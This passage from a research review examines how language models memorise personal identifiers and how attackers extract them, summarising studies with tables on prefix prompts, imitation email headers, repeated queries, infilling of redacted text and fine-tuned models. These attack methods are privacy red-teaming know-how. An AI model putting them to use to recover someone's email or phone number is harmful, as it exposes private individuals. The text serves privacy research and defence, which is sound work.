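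An internal unit is therefore not proof of verbatim memorisation. All of these experiments examine how a model represents a string it has just read, whereas an extraction test requires the model to produce a string that is missing from the prompt. A model could combine "Dana" and "Whitlock" when it reads them and still never print "Whitlock" after "Accounts Payable contact: Dana". Erasure even works against reproducing the exact wording, because the combined vector no longer reveals which tokens went into it, at least to a simple probe. When Morand and colleagues' models failed to reproduce a name, they typically wrote something close in meaning, which may be enough to answer a question but not to reproduce a phone number.

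### One location or many

A model can also reproduce a passage verbatim without storing it as an internal unit. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models in pairs. Both models in a pair started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same data, except that one also trained on new 256-token passages, repeated at set intervals. The passages came from web pages published after the Pile was compiled, so the other model had never trained on them and served as a control.

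Huang and colleagues compared two 160-million-parameter models, one that had memorised a passage and a control that had not. The control still predicted about 25% of the passage's tokens correctly, which required only a general ability to continue English text. For the remaining tokens, they copied internal states from the first model into the control. This could make the control produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never the next four.

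In a separate test, Huang and colleagues replaced vectors in the prefix, one at a time, with vectors from unrelated text. The model still produced many of the passage's later tokens correctly, whichever vector they replaced. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket and not on the prefix. They conclude that no single state contains the whole passage. The model memorises information about some of the tokens, spread over several positions, and may predict the others as it would in any text.

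Identifiers have less predictable structure than prose. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their passages, the models generally memorised shorter stretches, even though rare combinations could have served as distinctive labels. A phone number is more like shuffled text than prose. An email address is in between, because a model can often predict ".com" or a well-known company's domain but has no general rule for predicting an arbitrary username.

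Huang and colleagues also argue that verbatim memorisation after a single exposure is probably an illusion. Of the rare passages they examined that Pythia 6.9B reproduced, 54% followed templates, with the variable parts usually given in the prompt. Others were variants of more common text or followed an obvious pattern. After one exposure to a new passage, in a batch of 128 examples, the model could reproduce 12 tokens on average, or 5 if the passage was shuffled. This is strong evidence against storing a paragraph after one exposure, but much weaker evidence about a phone number, which may be only four tokens long.

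Memorised passages can be hard to delete, which suggests that a model doesn't store each one in a single location. Huang and colleagues tested methods for removing memorised passages from a small GPT-Neo model. After two of the methods, the model still produced 22% of the passages in full when given the original prompts, and 56% when the researchers shifted the start or end of the prompt or changed some of its words.

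Hughes, Duddu and colleagues later identified circuits, or sets of connected components, involved in leaking personal data (*PATCH*, 2025). Editing these circuits reduced the recall of leaked data by up to 65%. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) found that circuits able to start a memorised passage can also continue it, while some circuits can only continue one. Both findings are compatible with Huang and colleagues' account, because a component may be necessary for producing email addresses in general without containing any particular person's address.

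### Whole strings and their parts

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on whether models reproduce personal strings in full. The researchers wrote software to find email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) and North American phone numbers in the Pile. They checked a sample of the matches by hand, which left 483 genuine items. They then prompted six Pythia models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item, used greedy decoding, and counted how often each model reproduced the item exactly.

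| Model | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Overall, the largest model reproduced 13.6% of the items and the smallest 2.7%. Email and IP addresses account for nearly all of the increase with model size. The percentages imply samples of 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses, 61 phone numbers without the country code and 81 with it. The 3.3% for phone numbers represents only two phone numbers, so the differences between models in that column mean very little.

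Partial matches also received a score based on how many characters would have to change to make them exact, with 1 being an exact copy. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's average score was about the same halfway through training as at the end. With only ten tokens of preceding text, the average was still 0.34.

Email addresses behave partly as units. The largest model got the username right in 26.2% of addresses and the domain, the part after the "@", in 30.8%. If the two were independent, about 8% of addresses would have been entirely correct, but 19.6% were. Of the 56 addresses with a correct username, 42 also had the correct domain. Another 24 addresses had only the domain correct, which is a much smaller leak because everyone at a company may share it.

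An IP address usually has four groups of digits. The largest model got the first group right in 32.3% of cases, the second in 31.5%, the third in 24.4% and the fourth in 19.7%. If its accuracy on each group were independent of the others, it would get the complete address right about 0.5% of the time, but it did so 14.2% of the time. The researchers attribute the decline in accuracy to the model writing from left to right, since a mistake in one group becomes part of the prompt for the next.

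The largest model got the area code of a phone number right in 19.7% of cases, six times as often as the full number (the paper's text gives five times). An area code can reveal roughly where someone lives, but a model may also be able to infer it from a place name in the prompt. In all six models, the other seven digits were correct only when the area code was too.

A model that had memorised some addresses whole and others hardly at all would tend to get the parts of an address right or wrong together. The same pattern would appear if some prompts already contained the address, or a name from which the model could build it. This experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations.

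### Long strings and near misses

Even a string that a model has learned well may not come out whole, because the token probabilities multiply. If every correct token has the same probability, the chance of sampling the complete string falls quickly with length:

| Probability of each correct token | 4 tokens | 12 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96% | 89% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 54% | 8% |
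| 0.8 | 41% | 7% | 0.001% |

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, sampling produces a twelve-token address in full 54% of the time. At 0.8 per token this falls to 7%, even though the correct token is still by far the most probable at every step. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would produce the address every time in both cases. But it would never produce the full address if a wrong token were even slightly more probable at one position, and that position may well be the house number. A test that only checks for the whole string would score this failure the same as if the model had memorised none of the address.

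In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) counted the near misses separately. Diffusion language models start with blanked-out positions and fill them in any order, using the text on both sides. Wang and Asokan trained two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for five passes over 10,000 Enron emails. They then blanked out only the email address or phone number, as if an attacker had obtained a redacted copy of the messages.

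| Model and string | Exactly right | At most one token wrong | At most two tokens wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, email addresses | 40.5% | 43.4% | 47.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, phone numbers | 28.9% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
| Dream-7B, email addresses | 10.8% | 18.6% | 27.0% |
| Dream-7B, phone numbers | 35.8% | 42.0% | 47.9% |

Before this training, neither model got more than 2.1% of either type exactly right, so the high rates come from memorising the emails, not guessing. These rates are much higher than a developer should expect for text that appeared once among billions of other training documents. The attacker also had the text after the gap. Given only the text before an email address, LLaDA recovered 16.3% of the addresses.

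A model can restore many tokens correctly but recover few whole strings. In another experiment, Wang and Asokan blanked out a random half of the tokens in 100-token passages from the Pile. LLaDA restored 56% of the missing tokens but only 0.37% of the passages. Most of the correct tokens were easy to infer from their neighbours, which is rarely true of the digits in a phone number.

Near misses matter more for short identifiers. Dream-7B came within one or two tokens of 16.2% of the email addresses, a larger share than it reproduced exactly. If every token is a single digit, an attacker who has a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit has 90 other numbers to try.

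## How repetition, model size and prompt length affect extraction

Experiments that count or control the copies of a string in the training data have found that raw frequency predicts memorisation better than PMI does. Models reproduce strings with many copies far more often than strings with one, whereas PMI gives rare pairs higher scores. But frequency is much better at predicting how often models reproduce strings in a group than whether they will reproduce a particular string.

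### Three log-linear relations

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how extraction changes with model size, the number of copies of a passage and prefix length. They ran the prefix test, with greedy decoding and 50-token targets, on the four GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-J's 6 billion.

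A random sample of the Pile contains hardly any heavily repeated text, so Carlini and colleagues sorted passages into narrow bands by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each. They repeated this for lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, for a total of roughly 500,000 passages.

The share of passages extracted rose log-linearly with repetition, model size and prompt length, so multiplying any one of these by a fixed amount added a fixed number of percentage points. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. The share rose steadily as the number of copies increased from 2 to about 900. With GPT-J, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share from 33% to 65%. None of these trends can continue indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%.

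Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models complete more passages simply because they are better at guessing how a text continues. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Memorisation must therefore account for most of the difference.

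The high percentages come from a sample full of repeated text. When Carlini and colleagues drew passages at random and gave the models 950-token prefixes, GPT-J completed 7% of the passages, the smallest GPT-Neo model completed 4%, and GPT-2 completed 2%.

Repetition and model size affect how much a model memorises, while prompt length affects only how much of that memorised data a tester finds. A developer who tests only with short prompts will therefore underestimate how much the model has memorised.

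### Training without the duplicates

Counting copies in existing text shows only that repetition and extraction are correlated. Researchers can test whether repetition causes extraction by removing repeated text before training, which is called deduplication. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4, a large collection of web pages: the original, one without near-duplicate pages, and one without repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred more than 60,000 times.

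Lee and colleagues then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and calculated the share of tokens that were part of a 50-token sequence copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of about six to fourteen without making the models worse at predicting new text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) compared two of these models again in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generating a million texts from each and looking for copied sequences of 400 characters. The model trained without repeated strings produced about one-twentieth as much training text as the other.

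Kandpal and colleagues also measured how much repetition increases copying. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared in the output. On average, the models generated a sequence that occurred 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If the models had generated sequences in proportion to their frequency in the training data, the ratio would have been 10.

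This is much steeper than the log-linear relation, but the two experiments measure different things. Carlini and colleagues supplied the correct prefix, so the model only had to finish the passage. In unprompted generation, the model must first produce the words that lead to the passage. If those words are also repeated, repetition helps at both steps, which is a plausible explanation for the steeper rise, though Kandpal and colleagues leave the cause open.

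Deduplication protects personal strings less well than these figures suggest, because most such strings are much shorter than 50 tokens. If 200 web pages print the same phone number in different sentences, deduplication leaves all 200 copies in place. It also misses some long duplicates. When Carlini and colleagues tested the same C4 models with prefixes, deduplication reduced extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but it did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies. They suspect the software failed to remove every copy.

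### Differences between model families

Model size has a fairly consistent effect on memorisation among models that share a design and training data, but not across families. Chen, Han and Miyao (*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, 2026) tested 20 models from six families, each on passages from its own training data, with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token target. Within each family, memorisation rose almost log-linearly with size. Between families, rates differed by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, memorised nearly 10% of its passages. OLMo 3 memorised a smaller share than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OLMo 3's larger training corpus.

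Carlini and colleagues found that an OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed the mix of sources, but Carlini and colleagues could not tell how much each change mattered. Parameter counts are therefore a poor way to compare the privacy risk of two developers' models.

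The relation between copies and extraction is also less regular in some model families. T5 models learn by filling gaps in a text. The 3-billion-parameter version memorised 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. It also memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because the passages with fewer copies were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the log-linear trends for copies and model size, but also finds that models memorise structurally complex text less than simpler text when it has few copies.

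### Real email addresses and phone numbers

Most of the passages in these experiments were not personal data, but *On the Privacy of LLMs* studied personal strings. The researchers listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in the Enron emails within the Pile, and recorded how many times each one occurs. They tested seven models, from 70 million to 6 billion parameters, with three kinds of prompt. They ran each combination three times with 5,000 prompts per run, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs.

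The 63 runs recovered 1,843 of the email addresses and 1,091 of the phone numbers. The table pools the runs, so a string counts as recovered if any model printed it in any run.

| Copies in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Rate | Phone numbers recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 | 0.2% | 8 of 564 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 | 0.3% | 135 of 8,566 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 | 0.3% | 64 of 4,323 | 1.5% |
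| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 | 0.7% | 245 of 8,238 | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 | 2.5% | 264 of 4,146 | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 | 26.9% | 375 of 1,425 | 26.3% |

The recovery rate for email addresses stays below 1% up to 13 copies and then climbs steeply. Addresses with 14 or more copies are a fifth of the total but account for 83% of recoveries. The most repeated fifth of phone numbers accounts for 59% of phone number recoveries.

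The low rates for rare strings may overstate how many the models memorised. The paper acknowledges that a model can produce a real address by following a pattern such as first.last@enron.com. A model can guess phone numbers in a similar way, because colleagues' numbers often differ only in the last few digits. If a company used 2,000 of the 10,000 numbers in a block, a random guess within that block would be a real number one time in five. Such guesses would produce rare numbers about as often as common ones, which fits the nearly flat rates at the top of the table. The experiment doesn't separate these guesses from memorised strings.

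Model size had a large effect. The next table gives the average number of distinct real email addresses per run.

| Model | Blank email header | Sentences leading up to contact details | First 12 words of a real email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 88 | 3 | 75 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 263 | 18 | 184 |
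| GPT-J, 6 billion | 374 | 114 | 413 |

With the blank header, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model produced about 40 times as many real addresses as the 160-million-parameter model. The address-like strings from larger models were also more likely to be real. Only 0.3% of those from the smallest Pythia model matched the training data, compared with 7.5% of those from GPT-J.

An empty email header, with no words from any real message, worked about as well as the opening of a genuine email, and often better, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the results. The header probably worked because it looks like the start of thousands of training emails. The genuine opening did help GPT-J with phone numbers, revealing 180 per run compared with 76 for the empty header. Sentences such as "please send an email to" were the least effective for every model, although they are the most direct prompts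 for an address. These counts include any real address in the reply, whereas the prefix test counts only one particular string.

### Copies planted at random

Frequent strings in real text may also be simpler than rare ones, or differ in other ways, which makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by randomly choosing how many copies of each text to insert. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted documents into this text 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and kept similar documents out for comparison. They also removed web pages that matched the inserted texts, to keep the counts accurate.

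Some of the inserted documents were templated biographies of fictional people, with details such as a birthplace, a date of birth, an email address and a long random identifier. A simple test of memorisation is whether a model gives a higher probability to a biography from its training data than to one that Wei and colleagues had left out. The table shows how often this happened for models trained on 500 billion tokens; chance would give 50%.

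| Copies of the biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

A single copy left almost no detectable trace in either model. Because the copies were random, the rise must come from repetition itself, not from the kind of text people tend to repeat. The larger model also needed fewer copies.

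This test detects whether a biography was in the training data, which is easier than extracting a detail from it. But with the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew most of it to recover the rest with close to 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

Some details were easier to extract than others, even when they came from the same biography and had the same number of copies. The models reproduced email addresses accurately with every type of prompt. They could complete the random identifier when given the full preceding text, but wrote a generic statement when given only the name. When given only a name and nationality, they chose the right occupation from a list less than half the time, even when there were many copies of the biography.

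The effect of repetition also depended on corpus size. With the same inserted documents, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on a string's frequency relative to the whole corpus. Fifty copies in the Pile are therefore not equivalent to fifty in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. However, the experiment used only two corpus sizes, so it can't show whether a corpus five times larger requires exactly five times as many copies for the same level of memorisation. Commercial models also tend to be larger, which raises the risk again.

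Memorisation also depended on when the copies appeared in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models in which all the copies fell within one half or one quarter of training. The finished model had not retained the texts if the copies came only in the first quarter, but if they came only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on the same copies spread throughout. Tests during training showed that memorisation rose while the copies were appearing and faded afterwards. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest placing sensitive data early in training, although developers can do this only if they know where that data is.

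### The count of a string and the count of its context

An email address that occurs hundreds of times usually sits in a signature or header that also occurs hundreds of times. The sender's software adds the signature to every message, and each quoted reply repeats it. Because the two counts rise together, a frequency table can't show whether repetition of the address or of its context makes the address extractable.

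Suppose Dana Whitlock's phone number occurs 60 times, always in the same signature, and another employee's number occurs 60 times in different sentences written by colleagues. The model trains on "Northgate Freight, Tel." followed by Whitlock's number 60 times, whereas no long prefix precedes the other number more than once. A prefix test would probably recover Whitlock's number more easily, yet both numbers, with a frequency of 60, would fall in the bottom row of the Enron table.

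If quoted replies repeat the same signature five times in one email thread, the model can predict the later copies from the first. The five copies probably add less to memorisation than five separate emails would, so the raw count overstates the number of useful exposures.

Planting identical copies at random doesn't remove this confound, because each copy repeats the whole biography along with the email address. Wei and colleagues therefore trained further models on paraphrases. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each biography as many times as they had planned to copy it, and kept a version only if it still contained every personal detail. Each email address occurred as often as before, but the text around it varied.

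When the prompt contained the rest of the original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies picked the missing detail from a list with 100% accuracy, compared with 89% for the model trained on paraphrases. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the paraphrase model was more accurate at high copy counts. The smaller paraphrase model could not generate the details at all, so the effect depends on model size.

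An identifier doesn't need to recur in the same context to be extractable from a large enough model. Exact repetition mainly helps a tester who has the original text, while varied repetition can help an attacker who knows only a name. This raises the risk for someone whose phone number appears on many websites in different wording, especially since deduplication doesn't remove such copies. However, every paraphrase in the experiment contained the person's name along with the other details, so the results don't show how much a model memorises when a number recurs without its owner's name nearby.

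### Predicting groups and individual strings

The raw number of times a string appears in the training data is a good predictor of differences in extraction between large groups of strings. Email addresses that appeared 50 or more times were about 160 times as likely to be recovered as those that appeared once. Extraction also increases with repetition in planted biographies, in ordinary web text and in comparisons of models trained with and without duplicates.

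It is much less useful for picking out the particular strings that will leak. Suppose a developer had used the Enron counts to flag every string above a certain number of copies. The pooled results show how that would have worked:

| Strings flagged | Number flagged | Share of these that leaked | Share of all leaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, 50 or more copies | 4,422 | 27% | 65% |
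| Email addresses, 14 or more | 17,654 | 9% | 83% |
| Email addresses, 6 or more | 45,846 | 4% | 93% |
| Phone numbers, 46 or more | 1,425 | 26% | 34% |
| Phone numbers, 14 or more | 5,571 | 11% | 59% |
| Phone numbers, 6 or more | 13,809 | 6% | 81% |

Even in the most repeated group, nearly three-quarters of the addresses appeared in none of the 63 runs, though other prompts may extract some of them. A lower threshold catches more leaks, but a threshold of six copies flags more than half of all the addresses and still misses 19% of the leaked phone numbers.

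Carlini and colleagues found exceptions among longer passages. GPT-J reproduced some rare ones that were easy to continue, and failed to reproduce others that had thousands of copies. Many of the failures differed from the original only in unimportant characters. Chen and colleagues, who measured rarity by the average frequency of a sequence's tokens, also found rare sequences that models had memorised and common ones that they hadn't.

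Part of this unpredictability arises because a count of copies omits whether they came early or late in training, how varied their contexts were, and whether the string is an email address or a random identifier. Testing the model during training can capture some of these effects. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier work showing that a partly trained version of a model is a better predictor of what the finished model will memorise than a smaller, fully trained model is. A developer worried about one person's phone number would learn more from testing the model itself than from counting copies in the corpus.

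## How closely a name and an identifier must occur together

Counting the copies of a phone number ignores whose number it is. Someone who wants Dana Whitlock's number starts from the name, so the co-occurrence count, which is how often the name and number appear near each other in the training text, may matter more. Models do recover identifiers more often when this count is high, but they recover few from a name alone. The experiments on real emails also can't show that co-occurrence predicts recovery better than plain frequency does.

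### Completing a passage and looking someone up

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) distinguishes memorisation, which the prefix test measures, from association. A model associates an identifier with its owner if it produces the identifier from a prompt that someone without the training text could write, usually one containing the owner's name. Completing Whitlock's email signature after "Tel." requires only memorisation, whereas answering a stranger who asks for Whitlock's number by name requires association.

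Association matters more than memorisation alone to someone looking for a particular person's data. An attacker who has the text just before a phone number usually has the number too, because it comes next on the page. If the training text is private, the attacker has no passage to prompt the model with, but can easily find the person's name. Memorisation without association can still leak data by accident, or to someone who holds a redacted copy of the document.

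Huang and colleagues measured both abilities on 3,238 people whose email addresses appear in the Enron emails. They left out addresses at enron.com, which are easy to guess. These are the results for the largest model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Prompt | Addresses recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address | 285 | 8.80% |
| The 100 tokens before the address | 246 | 7.60% |
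| The 50 tokens before the address | 177 | 5.47% |
| The name, in an imitation email header | 40 | 1.24% |
| The name, in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03% |

The header and the plain sentence contain the same information about the person, so the difference comes from the format. A shorter version of the header recovered nothing. If the model had firmly linked each name to its address, a little extra formatting should not have mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models memorise well but associate poorly. Even the 1.24% overstates the model's ability to associate, because they copied the header format from the training emails, which their own definition of association forbids.

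Some of the 40 addresses may also be guesses, but probably not most. When Huang and colleagues used the same header for addresses that were not in the training text, the model got only 0.19% right. The addresses it recovered from the header also occurred more often, a median of 20.5 times compared with 6 for the whole list.

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, also argue that models tend to memorise personal data without linking it to a person's identity. Their privacy method therefore edits a model's memory of whole passages rather than the link between a name and an identifier.

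*Leak It* (2026) found higher rates in a completion test, even though it excluded identifiers that the model also printed after a mismatched prefix. It gave Pythia models the text before an email address or phone number in 500 documents from the Pile, and drew 32 continuations for each. In ordinary prose, the leak rate rose from 4.0% for the 410-million-parameter model to 12.1% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In code and configuration files, it rose from 12.6% to 35.8%.

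### A score for distance and frequency

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, came closest to testing an association statistic on personal data. They used 3,294 pairs of a name and an email address and 3,101 pairs of a name and a phone number, all from the Enron emails. ChatGPT had matched the phone numbers to their owners, and any mismatches would lower the measured rates. All five models were trained on the Pile.

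| Model | Email addresses, best prompt | Phone numbers, best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.21% | 0.03% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.49% | 0.03% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.21% | 0.10% |
| 6 billion | 2.06% | 0.48% |
| 20 billion | 3.31% | 0.81% |

The largest model recovered 109 email addresses and 25 phone numbers. The imitation header was again the best email prompt. For 40 of the 109 addresses, the training text contained the same header with the same name, so the model may have just completed a string it had memorised. The other 69 addresses, or 2.09% of the list, are better evidence that the model associated names with addresses.

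To find out which pairs the models recover, Shao and colleagues devised an "association easiness score". They measured the distance in characters from the start of the name to the start of the identifier, wherever the two appeared within 200 characters of each other. Each co-occurrence then adds a weight to the score, and closer ones add more:

| Distance in characters | Weight |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 |
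| 10–20 | 0.5 |
| 20–50 | 0.25 |
| 50–100 | 0.125 |
| 100–200 | 0.05 |

Suppose a name and an email address occur within 10 characters of each other 6 times, 10 to 20 characters apart 4 times, and 20 to 50 characters apart 8 times. The score is 6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 = 10.

In Whitlock's signature, the phone number starts 57 characters after the name does, so each copy adds 0.125 and 60 copies score 7.5. In a staff list that prints "Dana Whitlock 555-0142", the number starts 14 characters after the name does, and 15 copies of that line would also score 7.5. One line in the list therefore counts as much as four signatures. This ratio has no experimental support, because Shao and colleagues chose the weights rather than estimating them from the models' answers. The top weight requires the identifier to start within 10 characters of the start of the name, so it rarely applies to an identifier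 that follows a full name. "Dana Whitlock" alone is 13 characters long.

Accuracy rose log-linearly with the score, much as extraction rises with the number of copies, but at the same score it differed greatly between kinds of information. Shao and colleagues also tested the models on 31,161 encyclopaedic facts, such as which country a town is in. At a score of about 10, the 6-billion-parameter model got more than 30% of the facts right but less than 5% of the email addresses, even with the best prompt.

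Differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. The answer to a factual question was typically a single token, while an email address has several, and all of them must be right. A model can also narrow down a country from the sound of a town's name. Facts were marked more leniently too. A fact counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next ten tokens, whereas only the first email address in the output counted. Shao and colleagues add that encyclopaedia articles are more consistent than office emails. A score of 10 therefore can't serve as a general threshold for risk.

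In the study, accuracy was higher for facts whose parts occurred close together, and the larger models showed a similar pattern with email addresses. However, this analysis counted every co-occurrence as a separate pair, so a name and address that occurred together 15 times within 50 characters counted 15 times towards the average. The result therefore mixes the effect of distance with that of frequency, and the study doesn't establish a safe distance between a name and an identifier.

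### How the score differs from PMI

Unlike PMI, the association easiness score does not divide by how common the name and the identifier are. Suppose two employees' names are equally common, and each appears 20 times next to a phone number. One number is a direct line that appears nowhere else, and the other is a switchboard number that appears 2,000 times, next to 100 different names. If the names and numbers are equally far apart in the text, both pairs get the same association easiness score, but the pair with the direct line has a PMI 6.6 bits higher. A model might print the switchboard number more readily, but it would probably print it after the other 99 names too.

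The Enron email addresses show why the division matters. An address there almost always appears with its owner's name. If it never appears without the name, its number of co-occurrences equals its own count, and the two cancel in the formula:

PMI = log₂(N / number of times the name occurs)

Here N is the total number of pairs in the corpus. Repeating the address then affects PMI only through the name, but the score rises with every repetition, as the recovery rate did. This suggests that a weighted count is a better predictor than PMI, but this is an inference because Shao and colleagues did not calculate PMI.

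The same overlap makes it hard to tell whether co-occurrence matters at all. Shao and colleagues compared their score with a simpler figure, the sum of the name's and the identifier's individual counts. For facts, this sum was a much weaker predictor of accuracy than the joint count. The two measures can vary separately for facts because, for example, "Thailand" occurs in many texts that don't mention the Thai town of Lopburi.

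For email addresses, the number of times an address occurred and the number of times it occurred near its owner's name predicted accuracy about equally well. If an address always occurs beside its owner's name, the two counts are the same. The model may have learned whose address it is, or it may just be more likely to print a common address after any email header. There were also few successes to analyse. To separate the two explanations, a study would need addresses that occur equally often but differ in how often they occur near the owner's name.

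### Repeated queries

The tests so far gave the model one attempt per prompt, but an attacker can ask again. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker extract personally identifiable information (PII). The 3,333 people in the Enron list share only 404 email domains, so real addresses given to the model as examples may reveal the domain of the address being sought. To prevent this, the researchers kept one person per domain. They tested 308 people and set aside another 64 whose details the attacker might know. For phone numbers, they tested 436 people.

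The table shows how often GPT-J gave the right answer in the best single query and at least once over all queries.

| What the attacker has | Queries | Emails, one query | Emails, all queries | Phones, one query | Phones, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name only | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| The name and other people's details | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| The name and training text about other people | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
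| The training text before the identifier | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 4.1% | 11.7% |

(For the 39.0%, the paper gives 33.6% in another place.)

When the attacker had only a name, repeated queries raised email recovery more than fivefold. However, the attacker would have to work out which of up to 256 answers was right. The experiment also had no comparison group of people missing from the training data, so the 14.0% recovery rate includes an unknown number of lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts.

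Phone numbers provide clearer evidence because a name gives no clue to the digits. Even after 256 queries, prompting GPT-J with a name alone recovered the numbers of about 2 people out of 436, while prompting it with the text preceding the number recovered about 51. GPT-J had therefore memorised many more phone numbers than it could retrieve from a name.

With greedy decoding, placing five tokens of training text about other people before the best name-only prompt raised email recovery from 3.9% to 6.8%, even though that text contains nothing about the target. Nakka and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's resemblance to the original emails, which would also explain why the imitation header worked.

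### Fine-tuned models

Companies often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. Names are much more effective prompts for fine-tuned models. After two passes over the Enron emails, GPT-J gave the right email address for 58.1% of people and the right phone number for 11.2%, using only the name and 256 queries. But GPT-J had already trained on these emails as part of the Pile, so fine-tuning may have partly restored links between names and identifiers that it had learned before.

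Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the personal details. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, gave the people asking them fictional identities, and added exchanges in which a chatbot used those details, for example to draft an email to a doctor. They fine-tuned models on these conversations, then checked whether the right answer was among the 50 best guesses that a search program drew from the model. For the medical data, with only the name, the results were:

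| Model and identifier | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, email address | 7.88% | 15.85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, city | 11.08% | 15.74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, date of birth | 0.00% | 0.19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, email address | 5.45% | 13.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, city | 2.91% | 8.09% |

The models could not have memorised anything about these people before fine-tuning, so the middle column measures correct guesses. For email addresses, Qwen's guessing rate is half its final rate, which fits the finding in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that most addresses produced from a name alone are guesses. Dates of birth are much harder to guess, and fine-tuning barely made them recoverable.

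The prompt's format again mattered more than information about the person. When the prompt contained only the name, fine-tuning raised Qwen's recovery of cities by 4.7 percentage points. The increase was 14.7 points when the prompt also contained generic text in the style of the medical conversations, and 14.6 points when the added text was the person's own record with the personal details removed.

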